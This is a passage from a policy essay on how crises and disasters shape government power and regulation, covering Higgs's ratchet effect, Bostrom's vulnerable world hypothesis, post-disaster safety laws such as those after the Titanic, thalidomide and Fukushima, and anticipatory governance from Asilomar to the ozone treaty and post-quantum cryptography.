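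Higgs thinks the ratchet works only if the public already expects the state to solve economic problems. In the depression of the 1890s, the federal government offered no work relief and fixed no farm prices, because under the dominant ideology these were none of its business. It did intervene forcefully in labour unrest in Chicago, because keeping order was acceptable under the same ideology. Higgs also thinks people can disable the ratchet by thinking harder about the long-run harm of hasty measures. A sunset clause deals with only part of the problem, because it can end a statute but not the beliefs and contacts that people acquired while it was in force.

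Government has grown for other reasons too. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) cites figures showing that European states spent around 10% of national output at the end of the nineteenth century and now spend closer to 50%, despite very different institutions. In the United States, federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, while local government employment rose from 3.5 million in 1955 to nearly 15 million. War is unlikely to explain most of those local jobs, which include schoolteachers and police officers. Hall and Yonk, who support Higgs, point out that his theory leaves room for other causes.

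O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, tested the idea on all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This fits Higgs's complaint, in Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that economists look only at spending. He cites the young Americans who served in wartime departments and brought the contacts and attitudes they acquired there to decades of foreign policy work. He is right that power is harder to measure than spending, but an effect that statistics cannot capture is also very hard to disprove.

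In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Posner and Vermeule doubt that anyone has explained why the movement should go only one way. Civil liberties in the United States are wider than they were in 1918, despite several wars since. Even the nuclear arsenal has shrunk. In the symposium that Hall and Yonk introduce, Coyne and Hall trace the arsenal's growth to fear of Nazi Germany and then of a nuclear Soviet Union, but they also try to explain why it began to shrink in the mid-1960s, well before the Cold War ended. Yonk and Stamm expect less reversal between rivals such as the United States and China, because each country's expansion serves as a new crisis for the other.

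Most of the lasting growth in government that Higgs describes also did not damage democracy. Despite railway regulation and a large national debt, Americans could still vote against President Woodrow Wilson's party, which lost Congress in 1918 and the presidency in 1920. The Espionage Act is a more serious case, because officials used it again in the Second World War to bar scores of newspapers from the mail.

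### Technologies that might require a police state

Severe measures might be the only ones that work against a technological catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial, and some have been mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

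Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would find the same method. Governments could not remove such common materials from circulation. Severe punishment would deter most people, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction whatever happened to them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The state would have to catch them while they were still preparing, which would require watching everybody.

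He imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software would report suspicious behaviour to officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that, at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will eventually become extremely likely unless states get far better at policing their citizens, at cooperating with each other, or both. He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much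 on governance.

Mass surveillance addresses only one kind of danger. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, the threat would come from governments, and Bostrom says stronger domestic policing might make it worse. If millions of people slowly damaged the climate, the state could penalise them afterwards.

Bostrom thinks the public would accept extreme policing after a clear enough warning. If easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, he expects there would be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such evidence, the will to act may never appear. Even an acknowledged danger may not lead to strong controls. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

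The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts a strong reaction if an AI company causes a disaster. It argues that governments did little after Covid-19 because the public had nobody to blame for a natural disease. No deaths were conclusively linked to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the public could blame an industry, and the rules that followed made new American reactors uneconomic. The essay expects the long-term response to an AI catastrophe to resemble the one after the September 11 attacks in 2001, with new security agencies, much larger intelligence budgets and "a war in the wrong country".

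A larger security state would endanger democracy because a ruler could turn its powers on opponents. But it is not in itself a dictatorship. The laws passed after September 11 widened surveillance in the United States, while elections continued.

Readers raised good objections in comments on the essay. One imagined a disaster whose cause experts still disputed a year later, so the public had no target for its anger. Another thought the government might ban ordinary people from buying powerful chips while the laboratories carried on. A third expected a large disaster to produce strong rules but a small one to produce none. Washington's muted response to the AI break-in of 2026 fits this last view, although the break-in was far smaller than the catastrophe in the essay.

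### Control built in advance

Bostrom argues for acting early because a surveillance system on the scale he describes would take many years to build, while the warning before a catastrophe might last only days. He therefore considers building the system in calm times and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that cameras installed in every home would be hard to remove and a powerful tool for anyone who later misused them. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis, and suggests designs in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use the system. He acknowledges the difficulty and the danger, but says that even some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

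Building a surveillance system early does not necessarily protect freedom better than waiting, because the system would have to survive many changes of government. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of setting off a crash programme of surveillance in the next fifty years, and that such a programme has a 50% chance of ending in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 5% risk of tyranny. If the system already exists and there is a 0.2% chance each year that a government turns it against the public, the risk over fifty years is about 9.5%. Safeguards would have to halve the yearly chance to bring that risk just below the risk of waiting. These figures leave out the lives that early control might save, which for Bostrom are the main reason to consider it.

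Early controls also differ in how many people they affect. Bostrom's milder proposals include having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. A government could abuse that rule, but it would gain little power over most citizens. The reach of AI controls depends partly on hardware. One reader of the essay argued that regulation could be surprisingly effective if dangerous systems need specialised equipment that only very large companies can afford, but would be hard to enforce if anyone could build one at home on an old laptop. A government that wanted to enforce the rule strictly would then have to look into private homes.

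## Safety laws written after disasters

Theories of crisis government draw mostly on wars, depressions and coups. The political history of accidents mostly concerns safety rules. The historian Edward Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) lists mining accidents that led to workplace safety laws in the nineteenth century, railway accidents after which governments required safety equipment, cholera epidemics that led to public health systems, and London's "killer fogs", which led to pollution controls.

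### How a disaster becomes a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why Congress takes up some problems and leaves others for decades. He described three processes that run at the same time, with little connection between them. Officials and journalists come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups draft solutions and revise them for years, often before anybody has asked for one. The political mood shifts with elections and campaigns. A policy window opens when all three line up, so that a proposal has a recognised problem to solve and politicians who want the credit for solving it. The window closes quickly, because the news turns to other subjects or legislators feel they have done enough. Hardly anyone can draft a serious bill in that time, so the proposals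 that pass are usually already written.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines events that create openings for policy change. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or could have caused it, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Because the news reaches everyone together, officials and companies lose their usual chance to give their account first. A near miss can also create an opening, as the Cuban missile crisis did for arms control. Birkland also found that an event leads to little change where no organised group is ready to use it.

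The process usually starts with blame. Wiener (2014) notes in *Recalibrating Risk* that a crisis causes more outcry when people can identify a victim and a villain, and that an accident may seem more scandalous in a society that has become safer. Advocates then present a bill that predates the disaster as the remedy. Few legislators want to vote against safety while the deaths are in the news, so the bill passes, often by a huge margin. An agency must then turn it into detailed rules, and by that time the industry is still paying attention but the public has lost interest. Balleisen estimates that the whole process often takes a decade or more, and cites the rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis as an example.

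After an accident, the legislature usually passes a statute that gives the executive a defined job. Theories of emergency rule describe a different case, in which the legislature hands power to the executive because it is too slow to act itself.

### The Titanic and the Eastland

About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank in April 1912. The shortage of lifeboats was known beforehand. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, and shipyards had been building much larger liners for years. The Titanic, at about 46,000 tons, carried more boats than the law required. They had room for 1,178 people, according to the bookseller Menrva Books, but about 2,200 were on board.

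The sinking of the Titanic set off an international campaign for "boats for all". A conference in London agreed a safety convention in January 1914, but the First World War kept it from taking effect. In the United States, President Wilson signed the Seamen's Act in March 1915, nearly three years after the sinking. Much of the act came from demands that sailors' unions had made for years before the disaster, including better conditions and the right to leave a ship without facing arrest. President Taft had let an earlier version die in 1913. The new act added a requirement that ships carry lifeboats for 75% of their passengers, as Mental Floss' *Remembering the Eastland Disaster on its 100th Anniversary* recounts.

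The Eastland was an excursion steamer on the Great Lakes. It was top-heavy, had no keel and relied on badly designed ballast tanks, and its owners' repeated changes made it faster and roomier but less stable, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In 1904 it nearly capsized with 3,000 people on board. The transport historian George Hilton (1995), in *Eastland*, compared it to a bicycle because it was unstable while loading or unloading but stable under way. Safety inspectors considered only its stability under way and kept certifying it.

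On July 2, 1915, the Eastland's owners added three lifeboats and six rafts in anticipation of the new act. The general manager of a Detroit shipping line had warned that extra boats could make some lake steamers roll over. Most of the boats and rafts sat on the upper decks, but nobody tested how the added weight affected the ship's stability. On July 24, the ship rolled onto its side at its dock in the Chicago River, with a crowd on board for a company outing. *Remembering the Eastland* (Christensen, 2015) gives the number of dead as 844, all but three of them passengers.

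The lifeboat law seems to have contributed to the deaths without being their only cause. The Eastland had almost capsized eleven years earlier, before any such law existed, and Menrva Books' summary of Hilton calls the changes the final straw. The rules gave the owners a bad incentive because a ship with more boats could legally carry more passengers, so the Eastland gained weight from both. The campaigners had in mind a liner sinking slowly in mid-ocean, and boats were no use on a ship that capsized within minutes beside a wharf. A compulsory stability test would have been cheap, and naval architects already knew how to carry one out. Balleisen advises governments to consider every available remedy after a crisis, including the new risks that each one creates. The principle of a lifeboat place for everyone was still sound for ocean liners, and later conventions adopted it.

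### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

After a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States in 1937, a 1938 law required companies to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. This law later protected most Americans from thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from the late 1950s that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, thought the evidence for thalidomide inadequate and held up its approval, which kept it off the American market. However, companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use with little oversight, and some American doctors had received thalidomide this way.

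Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his complaint was that companies were selling minor variations on old drugs at high prices with exaggerated claims. His bill was stuck when the thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962. Congress approved the amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them in October. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed such a law without thalidomide.

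After the thalidomide scandal, the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The FDA no longer had to decide by a deadline, and it gained control over tests on patients. Only the control over testing had much to do with the scandal, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. Congress dropped Kefauver's proposals on patents and prices.

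Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much the law had reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he used data from 1948–62 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year. He attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

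The loss would matter little if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman checked the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. He classed 8 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of the 94 from 1964–70. This suggests an improvement, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. He calculated that consumers would have lost even if the law had ended all waste on bad drugs, because that waste was small compared with the value of the good ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

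*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas) objects that Peltzman's equation includes only the demand for drugs, so it counts everything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Advances in pharmacology had made safety testing more thorough and more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Any study of a law passed after a disaster has the same difficulty separating the effects of the law from the effects of the fear.

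A comparison with Britain, which Peltzman also makes, partly separates them. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. American introductions were therefore 54% lower than if they had followed the British trend. Peltzman's equation gives a shortfall of 66% for the same years, so about four-fifths of his effect remains. However, British doctors had prescribed thalidomide, and Britain began its own safety reviews in the 1960s. Both would have reduced the number of new British drugs and made the American law's effect look smaller than it was.

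Peltzman's article leaves out drug safety, so it does not count any disasters the law prevented as a benefit. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that such calculations are also incomplete unless they count the unsafe and ineffective treatments people use before a drug is approved, which would add to the estimated harm from delay. It seems that the law kept a good many useful drugs from patients, though probably fewer than 25 a year, and that nobody knows how many injuries it prevented.

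### Fukushima and Germany's nuclear exit

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused reactors at the Fukushima plant in Japan to melt down. Germany had been arguing about nuclear power since the 1970s. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) describes how a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, formed after the 1998 election, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the rest by 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, which took office in 2009, extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. Almost immediately after Fukushima, her government suspended the extension and took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline, all of them older ones, while about 250,000 people joined protests. By May it had returned to the 2022 deadline, and parliament passed the law that summer by a large majority. Designing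 such a policy in four months would have been very hard, but the government was restoring one that was about ten years old.

Jarvis and his co-authors estimated the cost by simulating a Germany that had kept its reactors. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants, and used it to predict how much each plant would generate with and without the closures. Nuclear output fell by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal replaced more than half of this and imports about a fifth. Gas and lignite (brown coal) supplied most of the rest.

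| Effect of the closures to 2017 | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| More expensive generation and imports | 1.6 |
| Climate damage from 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| About 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (the rows are rounded) | 12.2 |

Most of the total depends on how many people coal smoke kills and the value placed on a life. The $8.7 billion assumes $7.9 million for each death. At $3 million, the total cost falls to $6.4 billion. Jarvis and colleagues also estimated deaths using pollution monitors near the power plants, counting only people living within 20 kilometres. That gave around 540 deaths a year, or $4.3 billion at $7.9 million each. They call the two results remarkably consistent, although the second is about half the first. The published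 version (Jarvis et al., 2022) lowered the overall cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

Other estimates of the deaths differ more. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts avoidable deaths at 5,800 in total, while the campaign group WePlanet estimates 24,000 premature deaths from 2011 to March 2026.

Supporters of the exit dispute the comparison. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that emissions from German electricity fell while the reactors were closing, and calls the claim that they could have fallen further "revisionist history". But the effect of the exit depends on what would have happened without it, and emissions could fall even if the exit caused thousands of avoidable deaths. A better objection is that the exit sped up investment in wind and solar power. Germany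 raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after the decision. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the whole increase was due to the exit, their estimate of its annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Their co-author Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power in the data to 2019.

People may also reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster would have to be for the exit to break even. At $12 billion a year, closing the plants roughly ten years early costs about $250 billion. The highest estimates of the damage from Fukushima are about $750 billion, so the exit would break even only if Germany faced a one-in-three chance of such an accident over 21 years. One estimate they cite gives a 50% chance of an accident on that scale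 somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. Even the shorter period implies a German risk below 1%. If the exit cost only €3 billion a year, the break-even chance would still be nearly one in ten. A voter who knew these figures would have to be extremely averse to risk to accept the cost.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of German residents supported the country's exit from nuclear power. Deschenes thinks many lacked information about its costs, since a reactor accident is visible while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The Öko-Institut's *The nuclear phase-out* defended the exit in 2022 partly on the ground that it rested on a social consensus. When Russia cut gas supplies that year, the chancellor kept the last three reactors running until April 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power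 in Germany*.

German ministers shut the older reactors by administrative order in March 2011, before parliament had changed the law. This was the closest any of the three cases came to emergency rule. A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the order against the Biblis plant had been unlawful. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the exit law but held that the state owed the energy companies compensation for some losses. The accident did not strengthen the ruling party either. On March 27, 2011, it lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for nearly six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens.

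### Oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes

In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of their book *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) ask how regulation changes after a crisis. The book compares oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan.

The responses differed in kind as well as in strength. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, the government broke up the agency that had both sold drilling rights and policed safety, though Balleisen wonders whether the change was mostly cosmetic. After Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with one independent of the ministry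 that promoted nuclear power. Congress responded to the financial crisis by creating a bureau to protect borrowers. Wiener's list of possible responses also includes new managers, mandatory disclosure, heavier penalties and money for research. Nearly all of these responses apply to companies and officials.

Distance from a disaster explains little about who reacts to it. Balleisen argues that a crisis feels close when people see similarities to their own technology or institutions, which may be why an accident in Japan led to reactor closures in Bavaria. But France, which had far more reactors than Germany, kept them running.

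Disasters in these democracies usually led to new rules or agencies. Some of the rules were poor, and they harmed the Eastland's passengers and people living near German coal plants. But no government in these cases used the accident to weaken the courts, the press or the opposition, so the cases are evidence against the strong claim that crises normally lead to authoritarian rule.

Safety laws written after disasters are weaker evidence than they seem, because of how historians choose their cases. People remember the Titanic and thalidomide partly because famous laws followed. Balleisen and colleagues say they studied cases in which regulation typically did follow. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings may have led to no significant new regulation, and that the American acid rain programme, which Congress adopted in 1990, did not need a crisis.

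*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had rated their own progress in reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, between 2007 and 2015. Of these, 63 reported progress. But countries that had suffered more or worse floods, storms and other natural disasters than usual did not improve more than the rest, and if anything improved slightly less. Governments may overrate their own progress, and a flood rarely has an obvious culprit such as a shipping line or a drug company. Still, the result suggests that disasters lead to reform much less reliably than the famous cases imply.

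The same choice of cases distorts the evidence about authoritarian rule, because a collection of disasters that led to safety laws leaves out any disaster that led to a dictatorship. The three main cases also come from established democracies, and in each the danger came from a ship, a drug or a reactor, whose owners the state could regulate. When the danger comes from people, as in Turkey's failed coup of 2016, the blame can fall on the government's opponents.

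## Rules and plans made before the harm

In the best-known case of anticipatory governance, the scientists who stood to gain most from a new technology asked for the rules themselves.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later biologists learned of an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different organisms will join. Alarmed scientists at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards of recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources), and the academy put Berg in charge.

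In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that would splice DNA from animal viruses into other viruses or into plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. The committee could not enforce the pause, but researchers kept to it.

The evidence of danger was slight. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that a review in 1973 found no proof that any virus then used in laboratories caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available figures showed no change in their cancer rates. But, as in the Collingridge dilemma, nobody could calculate the risk from an organism that did not exist yet, and the experiments that might have settled the question were the ones suspected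 of being dangerous.

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, but Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, also pressed for biological ones, such as using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The debate was bad-tempered. When a British expert on epidemics asked one panel how many of its members had handled dangerous germs, they conceded that they had too little experience.

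Fear of outside control helped the scientists agree. On the last evening, lawyers described how victims might sue and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. The next day, all but four or five of those present voted for a provisional statement. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for most American research of this kind, adopted it as interim rules the day after that.

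The NIH issued full guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Scientists who ignored them could lose government money, although the guidelines were not law. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily. In 1980 a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission, and the NIH penalised him through his grants.

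Loosening the guidelines was harder than writing them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, admits that they needed revision within six months. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who thought it very unlikely that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. But the guidelines contained no procedure for changing them. Opponents of the research demanded hearings and environmental studies, and two groups of plaintiffs went to court. Fredrickson writes that the rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that they then loosened quickly.

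| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower precautions for many experiments, exemptions for others, and a public procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower precautions for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower precautions for more organisms, and less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Rules still compulsory for institutions with NIH money, with advance review of certain experiments |

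The 1982 version was a compromise. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, had proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He blames the lack of a revision procedure more than the strictness of the first rules. Walters is a sympathetic source, but the table supports him on this point, since the rules changed five times in about three years once a procedure existed. British scientists had chosen a short list of minimum rules to develop case by case, which avoided some of these problems.

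Alarm also led to demands for coercion, although there had been no accident. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on the research in 1977 and 1978. Some would have required licences, and one approach was to stop all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

The main criticism of Asilomar is that scientists kept the decision to themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." An open letter from the activist group Science for the People demanded public participation, but the delegates never formally discussed it. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the organisers reduced the question to accidents inside laboratories. They excluded ethics and deliberate misuse, and did not consider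 the release of modified organisms, which later caused bitter disputes over genetically modified crops. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. The omission of weapons mattered in 1982, when the NIH committee declined to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in them because the 1972 treaty against biological weapons already did, although the Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, was secretly breaking it.

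The criticism applies more to the meeting than to what followed. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing in 1976, against the wishes of many scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University, considered its own rules that year. In late 1978 the NIH committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. But by then the scientists had defined the problem. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this kind of self-government wins freedom for science in the short run but breeds distrust later.

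### Weapons

Governments had an easier choice with blinding lasers. By the early 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few were developing models that would burn the retinas of enemy soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought together military, legal and eye specialists to study the effects. In October 1995 states added a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

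The ban on blinding laser weapons required no difficult forecast, because doctors already knew what a laser does to an eye and that they could not repair the damage. States also gave up little, since lasers for aiming and measuring stayed legal even though they might blind someone by accident. The United States had been about to produce a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, but it changed its policy shortly before the vote and cancelled the weapon. The ban therefore came after the weapons existed but before they were widely used.

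Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, began under the same convention in 2013 and have gone much more slowly. A conference in December 2021 did little more than refer the issue back to experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to bind itself in advance, that the United States preferred a non-binding text, and that delegates could not agree how far restrictions should go when the same AI has civilian uses.

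In November 2026 the parties agreed that government experts would spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and would recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). About 100 countries, by the count in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, and the agreement was possible only because it left open whether the rules would be binding.

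According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used to some extent in war. If so, a treaty in 2028 would partly be a response to weapons already in use. Willing countries could make their own treaty sooner, as they did with landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

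Autonomous weapons promise a much larger military advantage than blinding lasers did, which makes them harder to control. The first attempt to control atomic energy failed because of the same difficulty. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onwards. Under his plan, no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange controls afterwards.

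Baruch's order would have let the Americans keep their monopoly while foreign inspectors examined Soviet industry, and the Soviet order would have made the Americans disarm with no reliable way to check on anyone else. The commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

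The plan failed even though the bomb had already destroyed two cities and its dangers were known. It was a response to the bomb's use, and the only harm it anticipated was the arms race. By October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, the two countries had nearly 30,000 warheads between them.

The Cuban missile crisis helped produce partial measures. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. But the United States and Britain had already proposed a draft of the partial test ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, whereas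 each could detect tests in the air from a distance. Both superpowers went on to carry out most of their nuclear tests underground.

*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argues that fear of catastrophe built support for arms control and could do so again for AI. Fear probably helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. But people were also afraid in 1946, when the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. The 1963 treaty, by contrast, did not require either side to give up its arsenal or trust the other's word.

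### Having a replacement

Protecting the ozone layer is the most successful case, but only partly an example of acting early. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Chlorine breaks down ozone without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

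The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. This anticipatory step was fairly easy because other propellants existed. International talks were slower, and in March 1985 governments signed a convention that promised research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s, a drop nobody had predicted. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

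The damage to the atmosphere had therefore begun before the treaty, but most of the skin cancers were still to come. The negotiators also acted without proof that chlorine caused the Antarctic hole, because the flights that established the link were still under way when they met. A purely reactive government would have waited until the flight results came in or the cancers appeared.

The rules helped to create the substitutes for CFCs that people often credit for the agreement. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and only regulation was likely to create one. American producers also preferred a treaty to a domestic law, because a treaty would bind their foreign rivals too. Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons,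 do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down.

The protocol was designed to be corrected. Scientists must review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for everyone without a new round of ratification. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992. The convention on conventional weapons has no such rule, so it has worked better for a laser ban that nobody wants to change than for a technology that keeps changing.

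Cryptographers prepared new encryption methods for a threat that had not yet arrived. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody had built, could break the encryption that protects much of the internet. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, invited cryptographers everywhere to propose new methods and to attack each other's. In 2022, before any standard was finished, researchers broke one finalist in a weekend on a laptop and another surviving candidate in about an hour. NIST published three standards in August 2024. Two rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third uses different mathematics, in case somebody finds a weakness in lattices.

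On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They withheld the details and wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the new cryptographic standards were unaffected. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told those responsible for the most sensitive American systems to speed up the switch to the new standards at once, as ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* also reported.

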